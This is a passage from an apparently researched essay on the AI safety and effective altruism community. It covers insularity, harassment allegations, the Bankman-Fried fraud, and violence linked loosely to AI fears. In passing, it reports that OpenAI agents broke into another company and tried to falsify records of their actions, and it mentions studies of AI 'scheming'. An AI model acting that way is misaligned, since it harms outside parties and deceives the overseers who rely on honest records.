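where the group's answer is the mean of the guesses. Say the true answer is 50. Four strangers guess 30, 40, 60 and 70. Their average squared error is 250, but so is the spread of their guesses, and the group gets the answer exactly right. Four friends who have talked it over all guess 40. Their average squared error is only 100, but they have no spread, so the group is wrong by 10. The friends are better guessers than the strangers and make a worse committee.

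A field's judgement gains from newcomers who are about as well informed as its present members but learned what they know somewhere else. Newcomers who know nothing also add to the spread of views, but they increase the average error too.

Many researchers now also use the same two or three AI models to suggest ideas, write code and interpret results, so they may be starting to get the same advice. If those models are bad at one kind of research, people may gradually abandon it without deciding that it is unimportant.

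### Research without outsiders

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own training, funding and publishing outside the universities. (Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient, so even this criticism comes from within the network.) Researchers had good reasons to build their own: academics long regarded the subject as fringe, even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and peer review in computer science is often poor. So many reviewers were using ChatGPT to do their reviews that the ICML conference publicly condemned the practice.

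When a field grows fast, its members can fail to recognise errors and old ideas. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, keep rediscovering methods that others already had. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this work "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and friendly grantmakers. A group of researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The group thought a small, close-knit set of authors who expected to find rogue behaviour might read too much into what they saw.

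Events since then have supported the scheming studies more than the comparison. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Cotra had worried about such things for years, but she still found she had been wrong about five important features of the attack. People can be right that a danger exists but wrong about how it works, and outside critics are most useful in correcting mistakes about how it works.

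Many insiders had already made similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, nine said that it relied too much on abstract argument, eight that it was too insular and four that people deferred too much to a few leading thinkers. The eight had different things in mind:

- Two wanted more contact with academia.
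- Two thought the field had been too quick to dismiss people who study present harms such as discrimination.
- Two said that it ignored other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that social scientists see values as something people keep working out between them, while computer scientists often treat them as a fixed list.
- Two disliked the jargon.

Some groups, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had kept results private to avoid helping AI developers. Ajeya Cotra took this secrecy as a sign that the results were not very good, since secret work gets little feedback and people with impressive findings are tempted to share them.

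The numbers are only a rough guide. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion and didn't raise every subject with everyone, so eight complaints about insularity don't mean that the other nine people disagreed. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to interview. Evan Hubinger defended its older theoretical work, arguing that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

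That defence also explains why the complaint about theory is the most outdated. Researchers now test their ideas on powerful models. The field is also less closed than it was, since most safety papers at the main machine learning conferences now have no link to a known safety organisation or funder. Manifund also lists new money for universities, such as AI Forge, a programme of two American government agencies that offers awards of about $1.5 million, and a British-led fund of over £27 million.

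Conference papers have passed some outside review, but reviewers mostly check whether an experiment is sound and rarely ask whether it tells anyone much about catastrophic risk. A lot of safety research has also moved into AI companies, where outside scrutiny is harder. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers closely before publication, and that most of their comments were about how a paper would look. Academic review may be slow, but conferences don't usually reject papers because the results would alarm customers.

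### When colleagues are also housemates and partners

In the Bay Area, a young researcher might live with her colleagues, date one of them and apply for money from another's best friend. Some of these ties have awkward consequences even when everyone behaves well. METR grew out of a group that Paul Christiano founded, and Transformer notes that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. According to Habryka, METR and the original group have mostly avoided Coefficient's money because of such conflicts of interest. But they have taken a large share of other donors' money instead, which leaves everyone else more dependent on Coefficient.

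In February 2023, seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME that they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people they had told. The article covered effective altruism as a whole, but much of the alleged misconduct took place in the Bay Area, where the movement overlaps most with AI safety. Many of the women would not give their names because so few people controlled the jobs they wanted.

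Several of them blamed the popularity of polyamory, in which people openly have more than one partner. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in a year to talk her into such relationships, and shamed or pressured her when she refused. Many people choose these relationships freely. The danger the women described came from men who could affect their careers, and it would exist in a monogamous community too. It is worse where work and social life aren't separate, because a woman who turns a man down at a party may soon need his professional recommendation.

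The same overlap made complaints hard to handle. About a third of the residents of one San Francisco house were effective altruists. After two women made allegations against a man who helped run the house, residents discussed them in a shared document and tried to estimate the probability that they were living with someone who had done something horrible. He denied both allegations and eventually gave up his role. In another dispute, the person who spoke to both sides and recommended what to do was dating the accused man. She told TIME that she had not considered it an official mediation.

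People could also use the importance of the cause to excuse misconduct. Someone who believes that a colleague's research may save the world has a strong motive to doubt his accuser. In March 2023, Bloomberg reported on a woman who had heard stories of sexual misconduct by men who led the rationalist scene. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes the passage in which her peers dismissed the alleged misconduct as a minor flaw compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

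Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted that harassment occurred but questioned whether the movement was to blame. She received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. If the community consisted only of the 6,000 people who attended its conferences in 2022, that would be one complaint a year for every 300 people. But nobody knows how many people belong, and many victims never complain, so we can't tell from this rate whether the movement is worse than a university or a technology company. Even if it is no worse, it has a duty to deal properly with the complaints it gets.

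A woman told TIME that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, expected her to stay at his home and made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. EV UK, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced that he was one of its board members and that the incident had happened more than five years earlier. He resigned. In a statement for the board, Zabel, Beckstead, McCauley and a colleague wrote that his account differed from the article in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes. They commissioned a law firm to investigate.

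Wise had known about the incident and was a friend of the man. The charity later found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but it had no rule for passing such a case to someone else and no clear policy on when to tell the boards. She fully informed the boards only after the article appeared. Wise said that she should have taken the pattern of his behaviour more seriously and sought more help.

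### Decline or nostalgia?

Professionalisation could help prevent failures like these. A well-run employer puts job candidates in a hotel and doesn't let a friend of the accused decide a complaint alone. Proper salaries also allow people with children or modest savings to join, whereas a field that pays badly will mostly attract the young, the well-off and the unusually devoted. And someone who wants a good career may test a model just as carefully as someone worried about extinction.

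Habryka's complaints about image are harder to answer. An organisation with a communications team and a large grant to renew has more to lose from an honest blog post than a small group of friends with a website does. The field may therefore have become better at handling misconduct but less tolerant of awkward opinions, and we would miss this difference if we judged its "culture" as a whole.

Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Researchers could ask members when the field was at its best. If most people name a year soon after they joined, they are probably nostalgic for their own early years, but if they all name the same year, something may really have changed. Outside experts could also grade a random sample of research from 2018, 2022 and 2026 without being told the dates, though the subject matter would often reveal them. Someone independent could measure pressure to stay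 quiet by asking grantees each year whether they had held back a criticism of a funder or an AI company. Habryka had heard from several people that they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, but he did not know whether their work got better, and nobody seems to have checked.

BlueDot would be a good place to start, because it is growing even faster than Lightcone's circle did. By Manifund's account, its staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months and should reach about 50 within another year. It has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of it in 2026, and decides its fastest grants in five days on average. It is also building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. BlueDot could write down now how it will choose who gets a desk, and let someone outside the organisation check after a year whether it followed those rules.

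## How far was community building responsible for the Bankman-Fried affair?

Sam Bankman-Fried caused the costliest harm of anyone effective altruism recruited, and his recruitment began with an ordinary conversation about careers. In 2013, as an undergraduate at MIT, he met Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill convinced him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Bankman-Fried took a job at the trading firm Jane Street.

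### From a career plan to a bankruptcy

In autumn 2017, Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. They planned to give half its profits to the movement's causes. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that almost all the early staff were effective altruists who had joined for that reason. The first money also came from the movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, lent $110 million worth of Ether, a cryptocurrency.

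The managers soon fell out with Bankman-Fried. In April 2018 four of them called him to a meeting at Alameda's Berkeley office and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying. He refused the next day, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. That year, TIME's sources say, Mac Aulay and others warned several leaders of the movement that he was dishonest. Those warned included MacAskill, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

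Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 as an exchange where customers could trade and store cryptocurrency. He told them that FTX kept their deposits separate from its own money. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he had colleagues change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. He used the customers' money to make investments, buy real estate, donate to politicians of both parties and repay Alameda's lenders.

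In early 2022 Bankman-Fried also set up the FTX Future Fund, with Beckstead in charge, to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. It gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months.

Then the cryptocurrency market crashed. Alameda's net assets fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), ABI's summary of the appeal ruling. When customers rushed to withdraw their money that November, FTX couldn't pay them and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th.

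A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The judge refused him a new trial in April 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June. Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court in September to review the case, and the government's response is due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The court accepts very few petitions. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, though White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he chose a kind that applies only after he has served his sentence.

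People blame effective altruism for the Bankman-Fried affair in different ways. Some say FTX would not have existed without the movement, others that the movement's ideas encouraged the fraud, and others that the movement's leaders ignored warnings. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

### Would FTX have existed anyway?

After FTX collapsed, a member of the effective altruism movement argued that the movement was probably a but-for cause of FTX, meaning that FTX would not have happened without it, and so may have caused about $8 billion in damage. The writer thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the movement's community building had done more harm than good overall, and put the probability at something like 10% or more.

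There is strong evidence that the movement made Alameda possible. The movement supplied a co-founder, most of the early staff and the first large sums of money, and it gave Bankman-Fried his reason for going into finance. TIME's sources thought that without the movement's donors, Alameda would have needed months to raise a similar amount and would never have got such good terms.

The best argument against blaming the movement is that a gifted young trader did not need a philosophy to get rich from cryptocurrency in 2017. FTX's customers came to trade, and its later investors came because it was growing fast. Perhaps Bankman-Fried would have built something similar with other people's money and misused that too. Nobody knows how likely this was, but if the chance was one in four, the movement's expected contribution to an $8 billion loss would still be $6 billion.

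The but-for test is also a poor guide to blame. The fraud might not have happened without MIT or Jane Street either, and a person who introduces a couple is a but-for cause of their later divorce without being to blame for it. In 2013 MacAskill had no reason to think that Bankman-Fried, then a student, would commit fraud.

Still, the movement can't take credit for its donors' gifts and disown the fraud. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, made his fortune at Facebook, which he helped found years before effective altruism existed, so the movement influenced only how he gave his money away. It also helped Bankman-Fried make his money, so it bears more of the responsibility in his case.

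The AI safety movement bears less of the responsibility than effective altruism does, because MacAskill's advice was about earning money, and AI safety was mainly one of the causes that would later receive some of it. But Tallinn was already a major funder of work on AI risk, and in those years the two movements recruited many of the same people in much the same way.

### Does the $8 billion figure still fit?

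Bankman-Fried argues in his Supreme Court petition that FTX always had more than enough assets to repay its customers, and that they have now been repaid "with substantial interest", according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The second claim is partly true, since many groups of customers have recovered the full November 2022 value of their claims, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise* (2026). Part of the money came from FTX's stake in Anthropic, which became far more valuable after the bankruptcy.

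The appeals court held that FTX defrauded its customers as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the passage). At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan refused to give him credit for possible repayments. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

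The $8 billion figure is still a fair estimate of what Bankman-Fried took from customers, but it is now much too high for what they have permanently lost, measured in November 2022 dollars. Measuring in those dollars understates some customers' losses, though. A customer who kept one bitcoin at FTX had about $17,000 at the time of the bankruptcy, so even with 40% interest he would get back about $24,000. By early 2025, when the main repayments began, a bitcoin cost more than $80,000. He had also gone more than two years without his savings.

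The repayments also do little to make the original gamble look better, because they depended partly on a stake in one AI company becoming enormously valuable at the right moment. Anyone judging whether it was wise to help Bankman-Fried build a company should also count the outcomes in which that stake was worth little and customers got much less. Counting only money that never came back might give a total of perhaps $2 billion, most of it from investors. Any figure between that and $8 billion would be reasonable, as long as the choice is clear.

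### Did the movement's ideas encourage the fraud?

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their likelihood. Relying on expected value alone can lead people to accept alarming bets. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda when it collapsed and pleaded guilty, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility, or overall well-being. She also said he was willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails if heads would make it more than twice as good.

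Suppose someone can repeatedly bet all their money, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a person who cares only about expected value would keep betting. After ten bets the expected value is about 22% higher than at the start, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840.

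The member who made the but-for argument saw another danger. Suppose the charities that effective altruists favour can buy a year of healthy life for $100, while other people spend $100,000 to buy one. A dollar then does a thousand times more good with those charities than elsewhere, so a scheme that cost the public $8 billion would be worthwhile if it brought them more than $8 million. Most people would see this as a reason to reject the logic, but a recruit who has learned to calculate this way without also learning ethics might not.

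Nobody has shown that Bankman-Fried made any such calculation. The best counterargument is that even if the Future Fund's $160 million had come entirely from customers' deposits, it would have been only 2% of the $8 billion. Prosecutors said he wanted to expand his power and influence. No BS Bitcoin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud* quotes Kaplan's view that Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was criminal and had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Many people with no interest in philosophy have committed large frauds. MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried's, and his book, published three months before the collapse, had warned about people who do harm while believing they are doing good.

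These explanations can overlap, because someone who thinks he will do enormous good with power has an extra reason to want it. Ellison's testimony is decent evidence that the ideas made it easier for Bankman-Fried to justify risks with other people's money, but it can't show that he would have behaved honestly without them. She was also cooperating with prosecutors, so she had an interest in how the court saw both of them.

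### Did leaders ignore warnings?

The most serious claim against the movement's leaders is that they failed to take warnings about Bankman-Fried seriously. TIME reviewed documents from the period and interviewed seven people familiar with the matter, some of whom said that leaders played down the warnings or treated them as a typical start-up quarrel. In an email seen by TIME, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but MacAskill continued to support him. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, he replied, "Very much so!"

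By then the movement had a lot to lose. The Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement had discouraged people from speaking out, especially those who wanted to work in it later. *The New Yorker*'s *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* argues that the leaders could not have known that FTX would collapse, but had every incentive to ignore warnings.

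The fullest reply is *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by another of the employees who left in 2018. He calls Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive who never seemed to prepare for their meetings and played video games during them. But Bankman-Fried let him tell job candidates not to join, and paid him for a promised stake in the company although neither of them had signed anything. The former employee thinks he could have predicted that FTX would have bad accounts. He still finds it hard to understand how bad they were, given that auditors and major investors had examined the company.

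Nobody TIME interviewed claimed to have warned of a specific crime, and nobody accused the movement's leaders of one. The warnings came before FTX existed, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, the year after the walkout. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while a law firm was investigating for Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures said in 2024 that the firm had found no evidence that anyone there knew about the fraud. It did not publish the full report, and the finding does not show that nobody there had reasons to doubt Bankman-Fried.

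If TIME's account is right, the leaders had enough information to be careful, though not enough to predict theft. They could have asked for audited accounts that covered FTX's dealings with Alameda, limited how much the movement relied on one donor, or declined to vouch for Bankman-Fried. The former employee would make such checks routine, because he thinks a safeguard is fragile if it works only when somebody spots the warning signs. Even the people who spent the most time with Bankman-Fried in 2018 disagreed about what the signs meant.

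### What AI safety lost

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. At its earlier pace, the fund would have given away more than $210 million a year across all its causes, about half of what Manifund estimates Coefficient gave in 2025. Some people had planned a year's work or left a job because they expected the money. Cotra's emergency grants helped some of them.

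Other projects shrank, including a competition in which the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about the risks of AI. The competition ended when the fund did, and Open Philanthropy later ran a much smaller one.

Organisations that had already received money could not be sure of keeping it. Under American law, a bankrupt company's new managers can often recover payments it made shortly before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, decided that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors and said it would return it. Effective Ventures agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023, FTX's bankruptcy team sought records from the Center for AI Safety concerning $6.5 million in payments.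 Even a charity that kept its grant might have to pay lawyers and leave the money unspent for a year or two.

The collapse also lowered effective altruists' opinion of their own community. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and 31% said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. Overall, respondents still felt fairly positive about the community. The true drop was probably larger, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to respond.

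The damage was hard to find among the public. Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, and in surveys after the collapse, few of those who had heard of it mentioned FTX. Nobody seems to have measured AI safety's reputation before and after the collapse, but by McAleese's counts the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund, gave away $60 million in 2025.

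The apparent quick recovery could hide a large loss, because ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and public interest in AI then rose fast. Without the scandal, the field might have grown faster or recruited a different mix of people. Some who would once have come through effective altruism may have avoided it and joined AI safety directly, in which case the scandal would not have reduced their number.

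Bankman-Fried gave political opponents an easy example of a donor who talked about saving the world and turned out to be a criminal. His early stake in Anthropic also makes it simple to connect him to current arguments about AI. But the attacks on AI safety's influence in Washington have mostly concerned Coefficient's money, Horizon's fellows and Anthropic's lobbying, and would probably have happened without him. His case may have made officials and voters more willing to believe the attacks, but that would be very hard to measure.

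A scandal can bring less of this kind of shame on a larger movement. Most people don't blame every environmentalist for the few who have committed sabotage, partly because there are so many environmentalists. If a movement doubles in size, it may have twice as many scandals, each doing half as much damage to its reputation. But a customer who loses his savings is harmed just as much whatever the size of the movement.

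### How one recruit can outweigh a thousand

Suppose a programme reaches 1,000 people, and 999 of them each do $1 million worth of good because of it. The remaining person does $8 billion worth of harm. The programme's average effect per person is

(999 × $1 million − $8,000 million) ÷ 1,000 ≈ −$7 million

Nearly everyone who took part did a great deal of good, and the world would have been better off without the programme.

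The table shows how many other recruits it would take to make up for one disaster. The $4 billion row could represent an $8 billion loss that had a 50% chance of happening anyway. The $2 billion row is closer to the amount never recovered.

| Harm from one recruit | Others needed if each does $100,000 of good | Others needed if each does $1 million of good |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | 80,000 | 8,000 |
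| $4 billion | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| $2 billion | 20,000 | 2,000 |

For comparison, about 6,000 people attended effective altruism conferences in 2022.

Ordinary evaluation would miss this risk. If one recruit in 10,000 caused an $8 billion disaster and the others did $1 million of good each, the programme would do slightly more good than harm, but at one in 5,000 it would do net harm. A programme with 1,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of producing no disaster at the first rate and an 82% chance at the second, so its alumni survey would probably look excellent in either case.

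The good outcomes are heavy-tailed too, and the average should include them. If effective altruism deserves credit for most of Coefficient's giving, eight years at the $1 billion expected for 2026 would match the whole $8 billion, and would more than match it if each dollar does more good than it would have done elsewhere. A recruit who prevented a pandemic or an AI disaster would do far more good than FTX did harm. The movement's average effect may well be positive, but FTX's customers had not agreed to bear the risk, and a positive average does not compensate them.

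The risk also varies between recruits. Bankman-Fried could lose $8 billion because he controlled an exchange, unlike a student who reads about AI safety on a weekend retreat. He reached that position in stages over nine years, with a loan, a board seat and public endorsements along the way. The person who talked to him about careers in 2013 had little information for judging him. Those who later lent him money, took his grants or vouched for him had far more, and checking would have been a small burden compared with what customers lost when they didn't.

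## How are the violent cases connected to the community?

Effective altruists recruited Bankman-Fried, funded him and vouched for him. The people accused of violence in connection with AI safety mostly had weaker ties to the community. From the closest connection to the most distant, a person might have:

- worked for one of its organisations, or received its training or money
- attended its events
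- joined a group that anyone can join
- only read its writings.

The more closely an organisation was connected to a person, the more it could have known about them, and the fairer it is to ask how it responded. A fellowship can check someone's references and then watch them work for three months, while a blogger doesn't know who is reading.

| Case | Closest reported connection | What happened, or allegedly happened |
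|---|---|---|
| John Sherman | Worked for the Center for AI Safety | Talked about burning down AI laboratories; no violence |
| The Zizians, 2022 to 2025 | Some members attended rationalist workshops | Six deaths |
| Stop AI's co-founder, November 2025 | Helped to found an open protest group | Alleged assault and threats |
| Daniel Moreno-Gama, April 2026 | Posted in PauseAI's public chat | Alleged firebombing; no injuries |
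| Two people arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, April 2026 | None reported | One shot; no injuries |

The person with the closest connection did nothing violent. The scale doesn't measure commitment. Someone who co-founds a protest group is far more committed than someone who occasionally posts in a chat room, but both belong to groups that anyone can join.

### Sherman's two weeks

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman, the former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, as its director of public engagement. He lost the job a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he described burning down the laboratories as the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values.

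Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language. He said he meant that once the public learns that companies are risking its lives for AI, the reasonable reaction is to shut the work down. This is believable because his whole plan is to win over ordinary people, and nobody has accused him of planning violence or linked his words to an attack. But a listener who is already angry hears the words without the explanation, which comes months later. Transformer adds that he still describes AI in rather hyperbolic terms.

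### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small group around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. LaSota came to the Bay Area in the 2010s and, like several later associates, attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that taught techniques for clearer thinking and hoped some of its students would work on AI risk. The workshops lasted a few days, so attending one is a closer connection to the community than going to a party, but a much weaker one than holding a fellowship.

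LaSota's blog combined worries about AI with strict veganism and an unusual theory of decisions, in which a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. LaSota fell out with the workshop's organisers. In November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a site in Sonoma County where the center was holding a reunion. They accused the center of discriminating against trans women, among other things. Police arrested all four, three years before the first deaths.

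- In November 2022, tenants of Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked him with knives and a sword during a dispute over rent. He survived and shot one of them, Emma Borhanian, dead.
- On the last night of 2022, someone shot the parents of Michelle Zajko, an associate of LaSota, at their home in Pennsylvania.
- In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Prosecutors charged a man with his murder.
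- Three days later, David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, died in a gunfight at a traffic stop in Vermont. So did Ophelia Bauckholt, who was in the car. Federal prosecutors charged the other occupant with murder and said in August 2025 that they would seek the death penalty.

In all, six people died in three states, two of them from the group's own circle. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any killing. Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third person in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in trucks on his property. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carries up to 15 years in prison. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, LaSota alleged abuse by other inmates and asked to go to trial without a lawyer, which the judge called a big mistake (Moise 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în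 închisoare*, relaying the Baltimore Banner's account).

In *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, Andy Ngo reports that prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with 15 felonies over her parents' deaths. Ngo is a right-wing journalist who is openly hostile to the group, and he puts the number of deaths at eight, so his report is much weaker evidence than a court record. He also writes that LaSota's lawyer expected a sentence of 15 to 21 months if LaSota was convicted. LaSota had already spent about 20 months in custody.

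The workshops gave some of these people a place to meet and a shared vocabulary. The organisers could reasonably have worried about LaSota by 2019, but by then the group was already targeting them. Well over a thousand other people attended the same workshops, and nothing similar happened to them. The workshops help explain how the group formed, but they explain very little about why anyone died.

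### Stop AI's co-founder

Stop AI is a small protest group that wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to court over it. The group describes itself as strictly non-violent.

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside. WIRED reported that the company had received information that a man previously associated with Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees. Stop AI then said that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It said he had also renounced non-violence, and that his statements made the member fear he would get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. The group said it had warned the police and the companies, and that he had left his home.

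Nobody at OpenAI was hurt that day. The account is an allegation from former colleagues, not a court finding. If it is accurate, the people closest to him noticed a change and reported it quickly, even though doing so did some harm to their own group's reputation. Members of a group that meets in person have a chance to do this that members of a public chat room usually lack.

### The attack on Altman's home

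Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to the driveway gate. Authorities say that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, tried to break in with a chair, and threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there.

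The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he travelled with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. The state charges, which include attempted murder, arson of the gate and attempted arson of an occupied building, carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm (a term that includes firebombs in federal law), which carries up to 10 years.

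Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, and a judge refused him bail later that month. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July the court had heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution so that the defendant can get treatment. His lawyer said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

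His known link to organised AI safety is slight. He reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He also wrote online essays about death and the danger of AI. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and the published charges do not accuse the group of anything.

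Police have looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, describes their search for a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. Records reportedly show that he spent the night after the call in Redding, in the far north of California, and the authorities have not said why he went there. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the woman may have known nothing about the attack.

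Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside the same house. Police arrested two people, who reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. They were suspected of negligently discharging a firearm, so it is unclear whether the shot had anything to do with AI.

### Does fear of extinction lead to violence?

Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone on Earth may come to see attacking them as self-defence. Transformer compares this to the trolley problem, in which you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of many.

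The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama fits this explanation. It included a warning of "our impending extinction" and names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes the writer as saying that if he is going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". If the document is his, he at least chose whom to attack because he feared AI.

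But the trolley problem assumes that pulling the lever will save lives. Killing Altman would not have stopped OpenAI, let alone Google, Anthropic or the Chinese companies, and it would probably have made the public more sympathetic to the industry and more suspicious of its critics. A person can therefore accept the whole argument about extinction, and even judge actions purely by their results, and still have strong reasons to reject violence, though a desperate person may not think that far.

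The explanation doesn't fit the Zizians well, because their alleged victims were a landlord, an associate's parents and a border agent, none of whom had anything to do with building AI. The theory about never giving in to threats seems more relevant to a rent dispute or a traffic stop, though nobody has shown that it caused any of the killings.

Fear of extinction is also too common to predict violence, since most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were at least somewhat concerned about extinction. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study political radicalisation, argue that extreme opinions and extreme actions need separate explanations, because nearly everyone with extreme opinions does nothing violent.

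The closest parallel may be the American campaign against abortion. Millions of people believe that abortion kills innocent children on a huge scale, which ought to justify violence if any belief does. The National Abortion Federation counts 11 murders by opponents of abortion since 1993, along with many arsons and bombings. So the belief that mass killing is under way can contribute to murder, but very rarely does. If the same is true of beliefs about AI, a few attacks over the coming decades would be unsurprising, even if every organisation in the field behaved well.

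### Illness and isolation

Moreno-Gama's lawyers attribute the attack to mental illness. According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, they said at the bail hearing that he was an ordinary student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record until his health declined. He began seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. They have since said he was acutely psychotic at the time of the attack.

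The prosecutor answered that the defendant had planned for weeks to rent a car, get a gun, drive to California and find Altman. She complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine acknowledged that the defendant might be seriously ill but found that he was a danger to the public. The judge said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently".

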